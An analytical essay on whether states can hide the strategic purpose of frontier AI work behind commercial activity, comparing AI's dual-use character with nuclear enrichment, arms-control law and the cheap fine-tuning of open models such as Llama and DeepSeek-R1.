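# Hiding the purpose of AI work rather than its existence: dual-use ambiguity and deterrence

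## What does it mean to hide a programme's purpose rather than the programme?

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. A state that wants the military benefits without its rivals knowing can hide the work itself, or do the work openly and hide only its purpose. Nuclear energy and rockets have long raised the worry that a peaceful programme might hide a weapons programme. Artificial intelligence may make this worry more acute, because the systems that companies sell to the public could be the same ones a government would want for military or political dominance.

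Two imaginary programmes show the difference. In one, a government secretly builds a data center (a building full of the specialised chips that train and run AI models) under a mountain. If a foreign intelligence service finds the site, the location alone is suspicious, because ordinary businesses have little reason to build underground. In the other, a well-known company trains its next model in public, raises money from investors, publishes test scores and sells subscriptions, while its government secretly plans to use the finished model to dominate rival states. Foreign analysts can photograph the company's buildings, estimate how many chips it owns, read its price list and learn nearly everything else about the programme without discovering the government's plan.

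The company gives its government commercial cover, meaning real or apparent business activity that hides a strategic purpose. In this example, the business and its customers are real. A strategic purpose is the aim of gaining military or political dominance over rivals, rather than selling products. Having a military customer does not by itself imply a strategic purpose, since a firm can openly sell translation software to an army whose government isn't trying to dominate anyone.

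### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that AI lends itself to this kind of concealment runs as follows.

1. Dangerous AI development and commercial AI development use the same inputs and the same steps.
2. So no step reveals the purpose of the work.
3. So a state with a strategic purpose need not hide its facilities.
4. So a rival who responds to observed activity either threatens ordinary business or misses the danger.

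The sections that follow test each premise. The steps themselves are few enough to describe here.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Its developer starts with pre-training, the broadest stage, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of data, such as the next word in a passage of text. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further, usually at much lower cost, on smaller and more selective data to make it more useful in general or better in a particular field. Developers combine fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for success, such as writing a computer program that runs correctly. Next, the developer tests the model and often uses it inside the company to write software or help with research, before releasing it through a chat product,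 a paid connection that other businesses build on, or files that anyone can download. These stages overlap, since developers often keep fine-tuning a model after deploying it (Hickey, 2024, *The GPT Dilemma*).

No step in that sequence obviously serves only commerce or only the pursuit of power. Hickey, who wrote the paper at OpenAI, argues that data, algorithms and computing power all serve both ends. Computing power that a state reserves for climate modelling can also run simulations for military planning. The abilities a model gains in training are hard to classify too, since long-term planning helps both a general and a logistics firm. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) add in *AI and International Security*, another OpenAI paper, that marked improvements in mathematics, coding and writing have tended to arrive together. A developer that wants only a better programming assistant will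 probably get other abilities as well. But both papers describe the technology from the developer's side, and neither reports an experiment in which outsiders tried to tell a strategic project from a commercial one.

Shared engineering is not enough to support the rest of the argument. Even if no step in the work reveals its purpose, the purpose can still leak through a defector, a budget or the identity of the first people to receive the finished model. A state that does not need to hide its facilities may still do so to protect them from theft and attack. And the rival has only bad options as long as it responds to activity alone.

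States might threaten a rival's AI project because they fear that whoever first builds a sufficiently capable system will gain an advantage that nobody can reverse. Pruet and colleagues observe that uncertainty about an opponent's imminent advantage makes preventive war (war started to stop a rival from becoming stronger later) attractive. The same fear motivates Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the 2025 proposal for states to deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

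Anyone who makes such a threat can err by treating a harmless programme as dangerous (a false alarm) or a dangerous one as harmless (a miss). *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, gives an example of each. In the false alarm, American officials see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is in fact preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The officials activate their sabotage plans, and China may retaliate. In the miss, the United States fails to detect a powerful new model design. Commercial cover would produce a different kind of miss, in which analysts detect the model, and perhaps even subscribe to it, but mistake it for an ordinary commercial product.

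### Activity, capability and intent

An intelligence service watching a rival's AI work may be trying to learn what the rival is doing and where (activity), what the resulting system can do (capability), or what the rival's government means to do with it (intent). Each requires different evidence, and a service can learn one without learning the others.

Activity is the easiest thing to observe, at least when it is large. Hickey suggests that satellites and sensors could detect a big training run by its power use, water demand and heat. But Pruet and colleagues warn that advances made inside a small data center may be essentially impossible for an adversary to see from outside.

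The problem of seeing a facility without knowing its use is older than AI. In 1967 a senior American official, arguing for inspections under what became the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, conceded that governments could often locate nuclear facilities on their own, but said that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection" (archival source, quoted in Vaynman and Volpe, *Dual Use Deception*, 2023). Nuclear inspectors at least had uranium and plutonium to account for, but if the premise about shared inputs and steps is right, an inspector in an AI data center would find the same kinds of chips, data and code that any commercial developer needs.

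Capability is harder to judge than activity. Hickey notes that an analyst who knows a missile's location and range knows most of what matters about it, whereas an AI model's abilities can be learned only through testing and experiment. Outsiders can test a model that is on sale, but not one that its developer keeps for internal use. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* challenges the common assumption that great powers will know how far and how fast their competitors have come, and so will recognise the critical threshold before a rival crosses it. The shock over DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gives some reason to doubt that assumption. When DeepSeek publicly released its R1 model in January 2025, having built it with much less infrastructure than American developers used, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise,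 according to the commentary in AI Frontiers. The company was no secret, but the officials had misjudged how good its work had become.

Intent leaves the least physical trace, and it can change after an observer has read it correctly. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that leaders who sincerely support the existing order cannot bind their successors to do the same. A model that a company trained for genuinely commercial purposes will still exist when a government with different aims takes office.

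A buried data center hides activity, capability and intent together, and its discovery reveals much of this at once. A company that trains in public reveals its activity, and reveals its capability to the extent that it sells its best model, but it doesn't reveal its government's intent.

### The security dilemma

Intent matters more because preparations for safety often look like preparations for attack. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. Jervis contrasts this with private life, where a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut any rival off from its colonies, so other states had cause to worry whatever the British intended.

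Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defense and whether outsiders can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. This gives four possible worlds. In the worst, which Jervis calls "doubly dangerous", attackers have the advantage and the postures look alike. Europe before the First World War resembled this world, largely because its leaders overestimated how easy it was to attack. In the safest, defenders have the advantage and an aggressor must adopt a recognisable posture. If defenders have the advantage but the postures look alike, the dilemma persists in a milder form. If attackers have the advantage but the postures can be told apart, peaceful states can still be conquered, though they get some warning.

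That warning depends on aggressors being unable to disguise their acquisition of offensive weapons, and on the acquisition taking a fair amount of time. Jervis thought it almost always does. Commercial cover is a way to disguise the acquisition.

Jervis also saw that transport facilities alarm other states more when they have no commercial value, because then only military reasons can explain them. In 1906 the British rejected a Russian protest about their activities in a district of Persia on the grounds that the district had strategic importance to Russia only if Russia wished to attack the Indian frontier, or to put pressure on Britain by making it think Russia would. A data center that runs a popular chatbot, by contrast, has enough commercial value to explain its existence, whether or not it also has another purpose.

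Where weapons give no clue, Jervis expected the level of arms spending to provide important evidence, though he cautioned that a heavy spender may be frightened rather than aggressive. AI spending is poor evidence of a programme's purpose. Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research and development budget of nearly every country. They cite more than $100 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2024, and several times as much spending on computing infrastructure by the largest American cloud companies in 2025. The US Defense Department's budget for research, development, testing and evaluation that year was about $140 billion. These figures are rough, and they acknowledge that public accounts do not usually separate the cost of developing AI from the cost of running commercial services. But technology companies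 now routinely spend sums that would once have pointed to a great national weapons project, so an observer can infer little from the amount.

The discussion so far concerns the difference between offense and defense, which applies to weapons and forces. A prior question is whether the technology is in military use at all. Hickey, drawing on earlier work by Volpe, argues that civilian-military distinguishability comes first for this reason. It hardly makes sense to ask whether a rival's stock of computing power is offensive or defensive until someone has established what it is for, but an observer can ask whether work is civilian or military at every stage from research to deployment. Hickey also considers the civilian-military line easier to draw, which is somewhat reassuring but in tension with the claim that no step in AI development reveals anything.

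### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the civilian use of a technology from its military use. Battleships are easy to tell from cargo ships, to use Vaynman and Volpe's example, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe first consider a technology's physical form (a warship carries heavy armor and large guns) and whether its civilian and military versions come from the same equipment and manufacturing methods. They then consider how states deploy the technology and how quickly a state could convert the civilian version into the military one, since slow conversion gives others time to notice.

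A technology's purpose can become harder to identify as the technology improves. In the 1960s, American intelligence agencies had little trouble telling scientific satellites from orbital weapons. By the 1980s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also use that ability to sabotage one.

Integration is how widely and deeply the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Long-range rockets have low integration because they do little besides launching warheads and putting payloads into space. Ships are highly integrated, and drones have become so as they have become cheaper. The more integrated a technology is, the more a state reveals when it lets inspectors check that it is keeping an agreement. Inspectors who visit a shipyard to count battleships, for example, may also learn about other military and commercial vessels that the agreement doesn't cover.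 Vaynman and Volpe find that states have rarely managed to control arms that are both highly integrated and hard to distinguish from civilian technology.

They expect AI to belong in that group. Military AI systems will probably resemble their civilian counterparts, with any sign of their use buried in the code, and AI is being built into so many other systems that states will hesitate to let foreigners examine it. This forecast is based on the general character of the technology. Hickey applies the same concept to each part of an AI system and finds more variation, with distinguishability very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for computing power, and high for the hardware that carries a model into military use. That hardware is easy to distinguish because a weapon with a model inside it still looks like a weapon. But observers can't learn anything from it about a government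 that wants the model only for scientific research or planning, since those uses don't require such hardware.

Nuclear technology also scores low on distinguishability. The same enrichment plant can produce fuel for power stations or material for a bomb, and a state can make much of its progress towards a weapon while doing only things that a civilian programme also does. But Vaynman and Volpe note that the two paths overlap only until the final stage, when a state turns its material into a weapon. The claim that dangerous and commercial AI development share all their steps therefore implies that frontier AI has no such stage.

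## Does frontier AI have a point at which civilian work becomes weapons work?

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with earlier subjects of arms control, lists nuclear technology as "separable (enrichment)" and AI as "inseparable". The reasoning is that power stations use low-enriched uranium and weapons require highly enriched uranium or plutonium, but civilian and military AI are the same technology in different settings.

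Power companies want uranium enriched to a low level and have no use for more, while AI companies have customers for every improvement they can make. Even so, the line between civilian and military work is neither entirely clear in nuclear technology nor entirely absent in AI. Civilian and military nuclear work overlap for most of the way to a bomb, and some military AI work still looks military.

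### How far reactor fuel is from a bomb

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, an isotope, or form of the element, that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, a slightly heavier isotope that can't sustain one by itself. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in a long series of centrifuges, each of which separates the isotopes slightly. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5%, and weapon designers prefer more than 90%.

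These percentages make reactor fuel look very far from a bomb, but most of the work is already done. Engineers measure the effort in separative work, which depends on the concentrations and amounts of uranium and not on the machines. The calculation starts with a value function:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here x is the share of uranium-235 and ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture gets purer in either one. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) defines the separative work S as the total value of the uranium leaving the plant minus the total value of the uranium entering it:

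S = P·V(xP) + W·V(xW) − F·V(xF)

F is the mass of the feed, P the mass of the enriched product and W the mass of the tails, the depleted uranium left over. No uranium is lost, so F = P + W. Combining this with the same balance for uranium-235 gives F/P = (xP − xW) / (xF − xW).

Suppose the feed is natural uranium at 0.711% and the tails are at 0.3%. A plant needs 11.44 kilograms of feed to make one kilogram at 5%, and leaves 10.44 kilograms of tails. V is 2.65 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. The work is therefore 2.65 + (10.44 × 5.771) − (11.44 × 4.869), or about 7.2 separative work units. The same calculation for one kilogram at 90% gives about 193 units.

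To make that kilogram from reactor fuel instead, the plant needs 19.1 kilograms of 5% uranium. Enriching that fuel to 5% took 19.1 × 7.2, or about 137 units, which is 71% of the 193. The table repeats the calculation for 25 kilograms of 90% uranium, enough for one weapon according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021).

| Starting material | Amount needed (kg) | Work still to do (units) | Share of work already done |
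|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,460 | 4,820 | 0% |
| 5% uranium-235 | 477 | 1,390 | 71% |
| 20% | 114 | 460 | 90% |
| 60% | 38 | 110 | 98% |

The early steps of enrichment take so much work because they remove most of the unwanted uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 5% has 19, and uranium enriched to 20% has 4. The share of the work completed at each level depends slightly on the assumptions. For a final product of 93%, the physicist John Holdren (2026) calculates in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that 71% of the work is done by the time uranium reaches 5%, and 97% by the time it reaches 60%.

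Holdren also notes that enriching a year's fuel for one large power reactor takes about 146,000 units, and that the same centrifuges could instead enrich enough uranium for roughly fifteen to thirty weapons a year, depending on the design. A large enrichment plant therefore reveals little about its owner's intentions. A plant too small to supply a power reactor may reveal more if its owner buys reactor fuel abroad, as Iran does.

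### What only a weapons programme needs

A state that enriches uranium far beyond the needs of its reactors gives outsiders a reason to suspect a weapons programme, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Some research reactors use uranium enriched to 90% to make medical isotopes, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and some naval reactors burn highly enriched uranium, according to a WISE Uranium Project report on India's enrichment plant near Mysore. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, counts uranium above 20% as highly enriched. This boundary is useful, but the enrichment process doesn't change abruptly at 20%.

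The more distinctive steps, together called weaponization, come after enrichment. Engineers turn the enriched gas into uranium metal and shape it into a core. For an implosion weapon, they also develop conventional explosives that compress the core and an initiator that releases neutrons to start the chain reaction. They may then test the device. Most of these steps have peaceful counterparts. Certain research reactor fuels start as uranium metal, mining companies use timed explosives, and oil companies lower neutron sources into wells. But it is hard to think of a peaceful programme that would need all of them.

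Latency is the ability to produce a weapon at short notice without having built one. Hickey gives the example of Japan, which is not pursuing nuclear weapons but has some leverage in security talks because it could make them. The steps a latent state has left before it has a weapon give other states time to react. Holdren reports estimates that Iran would need between a month and a year to fabricate weapons once it had the material.

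Vaynman and Volpe are right that the civilian and military nuclear paths separate at the final stage, weaponization, but outsiders may have a poor view of that stage. Weaponization needs far fewer people and buildings than enrichment, which takes a large plant that handles uranium by the tonne, and much of the explosives work involves no enriched uranium at all.

### Where the law draws the line

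Under Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to manufacture or acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", and not to seek or receive help in making them. Article II does not mention enrichment. Article IV recognises a right to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as a state keeps its Article II promises. William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told senators in 1968 that making parts with no use except in a nuclear explosive would violate Article II, but that enrichment for a peaceful programme would not if it was under inspection.

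IAEA inspectors weigh containers of uranium, determine its enrichment from the gamma rays it emits, put seals and cameras on equipment, and wipe surfaces to look for particles enriched beyond the declared level. Some plants also have monitors that continuously send enrichment readings to the agency. But inspectors can't tell from these methods what a government intends to do with the material. In 1990 Iraq began a crash programme to make a weapon from reactor fuel that was already under inspection.

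India claimed a peaceful purpose even for a nuclear explosion. On 18 May 1974 it detonated a device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The label was more plausible then than it sounds now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with nuclear explosions for excavation and gas extraction, and Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised other states a share in the benefits. India had not joined the treaty, so Article II did not bind it. But the plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes only, which gave India a legal reason to use the label as well as a diplomatic one. Canada rejected the distinction and cut off nuclear cooperation, and the major exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their controls. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, the physicist who had directed the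 work, acknowledged that the device was a bomb.

A device that can excavate a harbour can also destroy a city, so the drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty banned "other nuclear explosive devices" along with weapons. A state can't escape Article II by saying its explosive is for digging canals. The line between civilian and military nuclear work is firm here because it depends on the device, not on its owner's purpose.

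An earlier American plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), would have drawn the line much further back. It argued that outlawing atomic energy and enforcing the ban with a large force of inspectors would provide no security. It proposed instead that an international authority own all the fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and run the dangerous plants. A national enrichment plant would then have been a warning by itself, whatever the government said it was for. The Soviet Union rejected the version that reached the United Nations, which it saw as a way to preserve American dominance.

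### The same test for AI

In a 2024 framework, Hickey rates distinguishability at four stages: the inputs to training, the resulting capabilities, the system built around the model, and its deployment. The ratings are Hickey's own judgements, not measurements.

| Stage | Component | Distinguishability |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Algorithms | Very low |
| | Data | Low |
| | Computing power | Low to medium |
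| Capability | Generality | Falls as models become more general |
| | Specialist knowledge | Falls as models improve in key fields |
| | Uncertainty about abilities | Falls as uncertainty grows |
| System | Software | Medium |
| | Hardware | High |
| | Information environment | Medium |
| Deployment | Specialisation | Rises if military and civilian uses need different models |
| | Spillover | Falls if civilian advances carry over to military uses |

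Algorithms rate lowest because their broad principles are common knowledge and companies guard the details. Hickey puts a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in the same category. Weights fit into fairly small files, so a thief or a government could move a finished model without attracting attention.

Data is slightly more revealing. Pre-training data is too general to show much about a developer's plans, but thousands of labelled satellite images of missile launchers in the fine-tuning data would be some evidence of a military purpose. However, an inspector would need inside access to find them, and a developer can add such data late and cheaply.

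Computing power looks like the best candidate for an equivalent of enriched uranium. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and a large training run is conspicuous. Finding out what the model is for is much harder, because the same general kind of chip is used for games, finance and science. Hickey sees a partial clue in battlefield equipment, which has to be durable, secure and reliable more than fast, and so will probably use older types of chip. But military research and intelligence processing have no such requirement and can run on the chips that businesses buy.

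Inspectors can compare a uranium plant's enrichment level with what its owner's reactors need, and 60% is far above the 5% typical of power reactor fuel. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation in a training run, but there is no level at which commercial developers lose interest. They compete to train larger and better models because customers pay for the results. If a government asked a company for the most capable model it could build, the company's shareholders would want the same thing.

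Regulators can still set thresholds. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Such a rule identifies models that might be dangerous, but not which of their developers have a strategic purpose.

### Capabilities, systems and deployment

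At the capability stage, Hickey's main concern is generality. A model that helps doctors with diagnoses could help medics sort casualties on a battlefield, and one that answers customers' questions could be adapted to analyse intelligence reports. Narrow systems avoid this problem and can reassure a rival. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile defence system that can intercept short- and medium-range missiles but not longer-range ones. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in the Black Sea because it would do little against Russian missiles and was plainly aimed at Iran's. A more general model might also learn to predict the paths of long-range missiles, though the interceptors would still need changes to hit those missiles.

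Developers often test civilian models in the open, but armed forces usually test theirs in secret. Hickey therefore expects civilian and military capability to become harder to separate as the models improve.

Hickey's ratings rise at the system stage, where engineers connect a model to software, equipment and users. Hardware gets the highest rating in the table, partly because outsiders can watch where its owner tests and deploys it. Software gets a medium rating. A program for planning commercial deliveries can be adapted to military supply, but companies have rules about who may use their products and can sometimes detect violations. These safeguards largely disappear when a developer publishes the model's weights, since anyone who downloads the weights can remove the restrictions. Hickey also rates the information environment as medium, because AI makes it easier both to fabricate evidence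 and to compare satellite images, sensor readings and documents. Nobody yet knows which effect will be larger.

At the deployment stage, the answer depends on whether armies and businesses use the same models. A drone needs quick spatial navigation on a small onboard computer, whereas an office assistant needs broad analytical ability and can run in a distant data center. Hickey suggests measuring the connection between the two sectors by how much military capability improves when civilian capability improves by a given amount. If the ratio is close to one, the two sectors are hard to tell apart. Hickey thought the ratio was low in 2024 because the armed forces had barely adopted these models. Adoption has since begun to grow. According to an interview in War on the Rocks, the Pentagon has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran.

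Civilian and military AI work become easier to distinguish as a model gets closer to a weapon, much as they do in a nuclear programme, so overall the ratings do not support the claim that the two are completely inseparable. But in AI, the expensive and impressive work is finished by the time the difference is clearer, and what remains may be a small software project.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

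Some critics want to drop the comparison with nuclear weapons altogether. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 AI Frontiers commentary, gives three reasons. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Governments can't withhold any AI input as effectively as plutonium or enriched uranium, since chips are smuggled and better algorithms reduce the need for them. And AI's strategic value rises gradually, with old models worse than new ones, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old, crude one changes how other states treat it.

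The last reason bears on whether there is a point at which AI becomes a weapon. If AI's value rises smoothly, there is no such point, but there is also less reason to sabotage a rival who is slightly ahead. The commentary concedes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might change this by giving its creator a lasting advantage, though it calls the idea unproven. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction worry about exactly this possibility, and nobody knows in advance what it would look like from outside.

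Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, agrees with two other experts that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful, general capability. Gibbons mainly worries that malicious users will misuse released models, but the point also matters for commercial cover, because an AI company may have good reason to advertise the kind of dangerous product that a nuclear state has to guard.

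Gibbons also cites American officials who treat the Manhattan Project as a model to follow. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". A foreign analyst could reasonably take these remarks as evidence that the United States has a strategic purpose, even if most of the companies involved are only trying to sell software.

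The nuclear comparison is still useful. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) acknowledges that no analogy fits perfectly but keeps nuclear arms control as its main model, partly because AI researchers already share some intuitions about deterrence. That supports using the analogy for explanation, though it isn't evidence that the technologies behave alike. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of the benefits do not depend on similarity. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful too. For instance, a policy of acting only after a rival starts weaponization might never take effect with AI.

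### Where AI work still looks military

The best objection to the claim that AI has no weapons stage comes from the history of ordinary military technology. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* (Tabarrok, 2024) responds to a prediction that the American government would take over AI research, but its argument applies here too. Most military technologies rest on an open industrial base, and governments keep only the last few steps secret. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, for example, but no government ran a Manhattan Project for electricity. A country with excellent power stations still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. Nuclear weapons are unusual because governments control so much of the production chain.

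If AI is like electricity, its weapons stage is whatever a military adds to a commercial model, which could include classified data, links to secret databases, specialised tools, and months of testing with soldiers. Hickey lists similar costs of converting civilian models to military use. Some of this work leaves evidence, because armed forces sign contracts, train staff and hold exercises, and weapons eventually have to appear outdoors.

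Even when such a stage exists, outsiders cannot always see it. A bomber has to leave its hangar to be useful, but a model connected to classified files can work entirely inside a government computer room. A technology can also change the balance of power with very little military addition. Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI give the example of the marine chronometer, an accurate clock developed for commercial navigation. It let ships determine their longitude, and European navies could soon threaten nations that had been safe from them.

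*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) argues for a sharper separation between two kinds of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across many kinds of work. Companies build "low-AGI" for the public, while states build "high-AGI" for defense and intelligence. Low-AGI is designed for scale and many different uses, and its development follows product schedules and is subject to regulators and public opinion. High-AGI is designed for robustness and predictable behaviour in closed systems, and its development responds to political events under a chain of command. Max acknowledges that techniques pass from one to the other through hiring, reverse-engineering and espionage.

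Max's categories may describe openly military projects quite well. They are less useful when a project has commercial cover, because a company with a secret government backer would still show most of the signs of low-AGI, such as releasing products on schedule, answering to regulators and designing for millions of users. The categories also depend largely on who controls a system and why, which is what an outsider is trying to find out.

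### The capability that needs no weapons stage

All these objections are strongest for AI used in weapons, on battlefields or in intelligence agencies. Rivals may be more afraid of automated AI research, in which AI systems do AI research and development without human researchers. This possibility is central to the MAIM proposal, which calls it "intelligence recursion". If each generation of models could quickly build a better one, a small lead might become very large.

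Automating research requires a model that is good at writing software, designing experiments and interpreting results, and the developer would naturally run it on its own computers. It doesn't require missiles, classified data or military users. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to automate research, since it would produce better products sooner and more cheaply. Hickey thinks civilian and military models are likely to be most alike in scientific, engineering and military research, and expects governments to resist limits on research because its benefits are so broad.

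A state that gains an advantage through research must still put it to use. If its models design a better missile defence, somebody has to build the interceptors, and other states may notice the factories and the tests. Building them would be a distinctive stage of weapons work, though it might come too late for a rival to catch up. Cyberattacks offer less warning because they need no special hardware and, as Hickey points out, the victim may not identify the threat until after the attack. A rival's warning depends on how much a government must add to a general model before using it against other states, which may be very little.

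## How cheaply can a commercial model be given a strategic purpose?

A government that wants to use a finished commercial model against its rivals doesn't have to repeat the expensive initial training. It can train the model a little further, give it new instructions or connect it to new sources of information, even long after the company began selling it. These changes are cheap, and an outsider would have trouble seeing them. How much they add is less clear, because in published experiments late training has sometimes greatly improved a model's abilities and sometimes barely improved them.

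### What fine-tuning changes

Pre-training starts with random weights and adjusts each one slightly after every round of predictions to reduce the errors. After trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and some ability to reason. Fine-tuning makes the same kind of adjustment to the pre-trained weights. The model already has most of the abilities it needs, so it mainly has to learn when to use them, what form its answers should take and whatever specialist knowledge it lacks.

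Engineers often estimate the computation in a training run as

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Fine-tuning leaves N unchanged, so the cost depends on D. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model on one trillion tokens and then fine-tunes it on 100,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. The documents contain 100 million tokens, and one pass through them takes a ten-thousandth of the computation that pre-training took.

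An adapter, a small set of extra numbers that works alongside the original weights, makes fine-tuning cheaper still. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, describes one kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), as crucial to Chinese researchers' work on Western models. Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids. LoRA leaves each grid W alone, adds the product of two thin grids, and trains only those:

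W′ = W + BA

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 160,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. Training still requires running the whole model, but it needs much less memory. The adapter can also be a separate file, which leaves the commercial model unchanged, so testing that model reveals nothing about the adapter.

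Some changes of purpose need no further training. A prompt can supply instructions and background documents, and tools let a model search a database or run programs. If a government wanted a good commercial model to do AI research, it might only have to decide how many copies to run and what work to assign them.

### What later training costs

Few developers publish how much computing each training stage takes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports this for a model with 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit. Base training took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took about 9 more days. After the first release, the team continued the reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 chips to produce an improved version.

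DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model whose release surprised American officials, was built from DeepSeek-V3, a finished base model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used 512 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, for about 198 hours on an experimental model and 80 hours on R1 itself. The table prices both projects at $2 per chip-hour, the rate both teams use.

| Model | Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
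|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Base training | 1,155,000 | $2.31 million |
| | First round of later training | 221,000 | $0.44 million |
| | Extended reinforcement learning | 113,000 | $0.23 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Base training (V3) | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |
| | Later training | 147,000 | $0.29 million |

The Olmo team spent about 29 cents on later training for every dollar it spent on base training, and DeepSeek spent about 5 cents. The first two Olmo rows include the cost of the whole cluster, although some jobs used only part of it, and none of the figures covers salaries or most of the preliminary research. A single fine-tuning run can cost far less than these totals. The Olmo team tried four settings for one kind of fine-tuning. Each used 256 chips for 36 hours, which comes to about $18,000, or less than 1% of the cost of base training.

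A government that starts with an open model doesn't pay for base training. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that users had downloaded the open model R1 10.9 million times.

The $294,000 DeepSeek spent turning V3 into R1 improved the model much more in some subjects than in others. V3 solved 39% of the problems in a difficult American high school mathematics competition, while R1 solved 80%. In competitive programming, the model rose from the 59th percentile of human contestants to the 96th. On a broad test of general knowledge, its score rose only from 88.5% to 90.8%.

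An observer who watches for large runs would probably miss this kind of improvement. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* notes that V3 trained on 2,048 chips. At that size, its 2.8 million chip-hours take about eight weeks. R1's later training used 512 chips for about twelve days. The observer could set a lower threshold, but 512 chips rent for about $25,000 a day, which many companies and universities can afford, so it would also catch a great deal of ordinary work.

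Legal thresholds have a similar weakness. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold for general models at 10^26 operations. By the formula above, Olmo's pre-training took about 10^24, a hundredth of that. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) object that such thresholds effectively exempt military use of commercial models, including those that companies fine-tune on military data.

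### The Chinese adaptation of Llama

In 2024 six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, described a model called ChatBIT. They had fine-tuned an early version of Llama, which the American company Meta lets anyone download, to process intelligence and answer military questions. They used a version with 13 billion weights and only 100,000 records of military dialogue, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). Cheung puts the original model's training data at a trillion tokens, so the proportions may have been close to those in the example above.

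ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, an academic adaptation of the same Llama model, on two standard measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. It also described the US Army Research Laboratory correctly, while Vicuna did not. The fine-tuning apparently taught the model some military facts and vocabulary, but matching a reference text is a poor test of whether it would help a commander. The researchers did not say whether the army had put ChatBIT into service, and Reuters could not confirm its abilities. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean". Meta had an interest in playing the project down, but the published results give little reason to disagree.

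Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company said the Chinese army had no authorisation, but Meta had few ways to enforce its terms once the weights were public. Reuters and Cheung learned of ChatBIT because its developers wrote academic papers about it. Neither Reuters nor Cheung mentions any sign of the training run.

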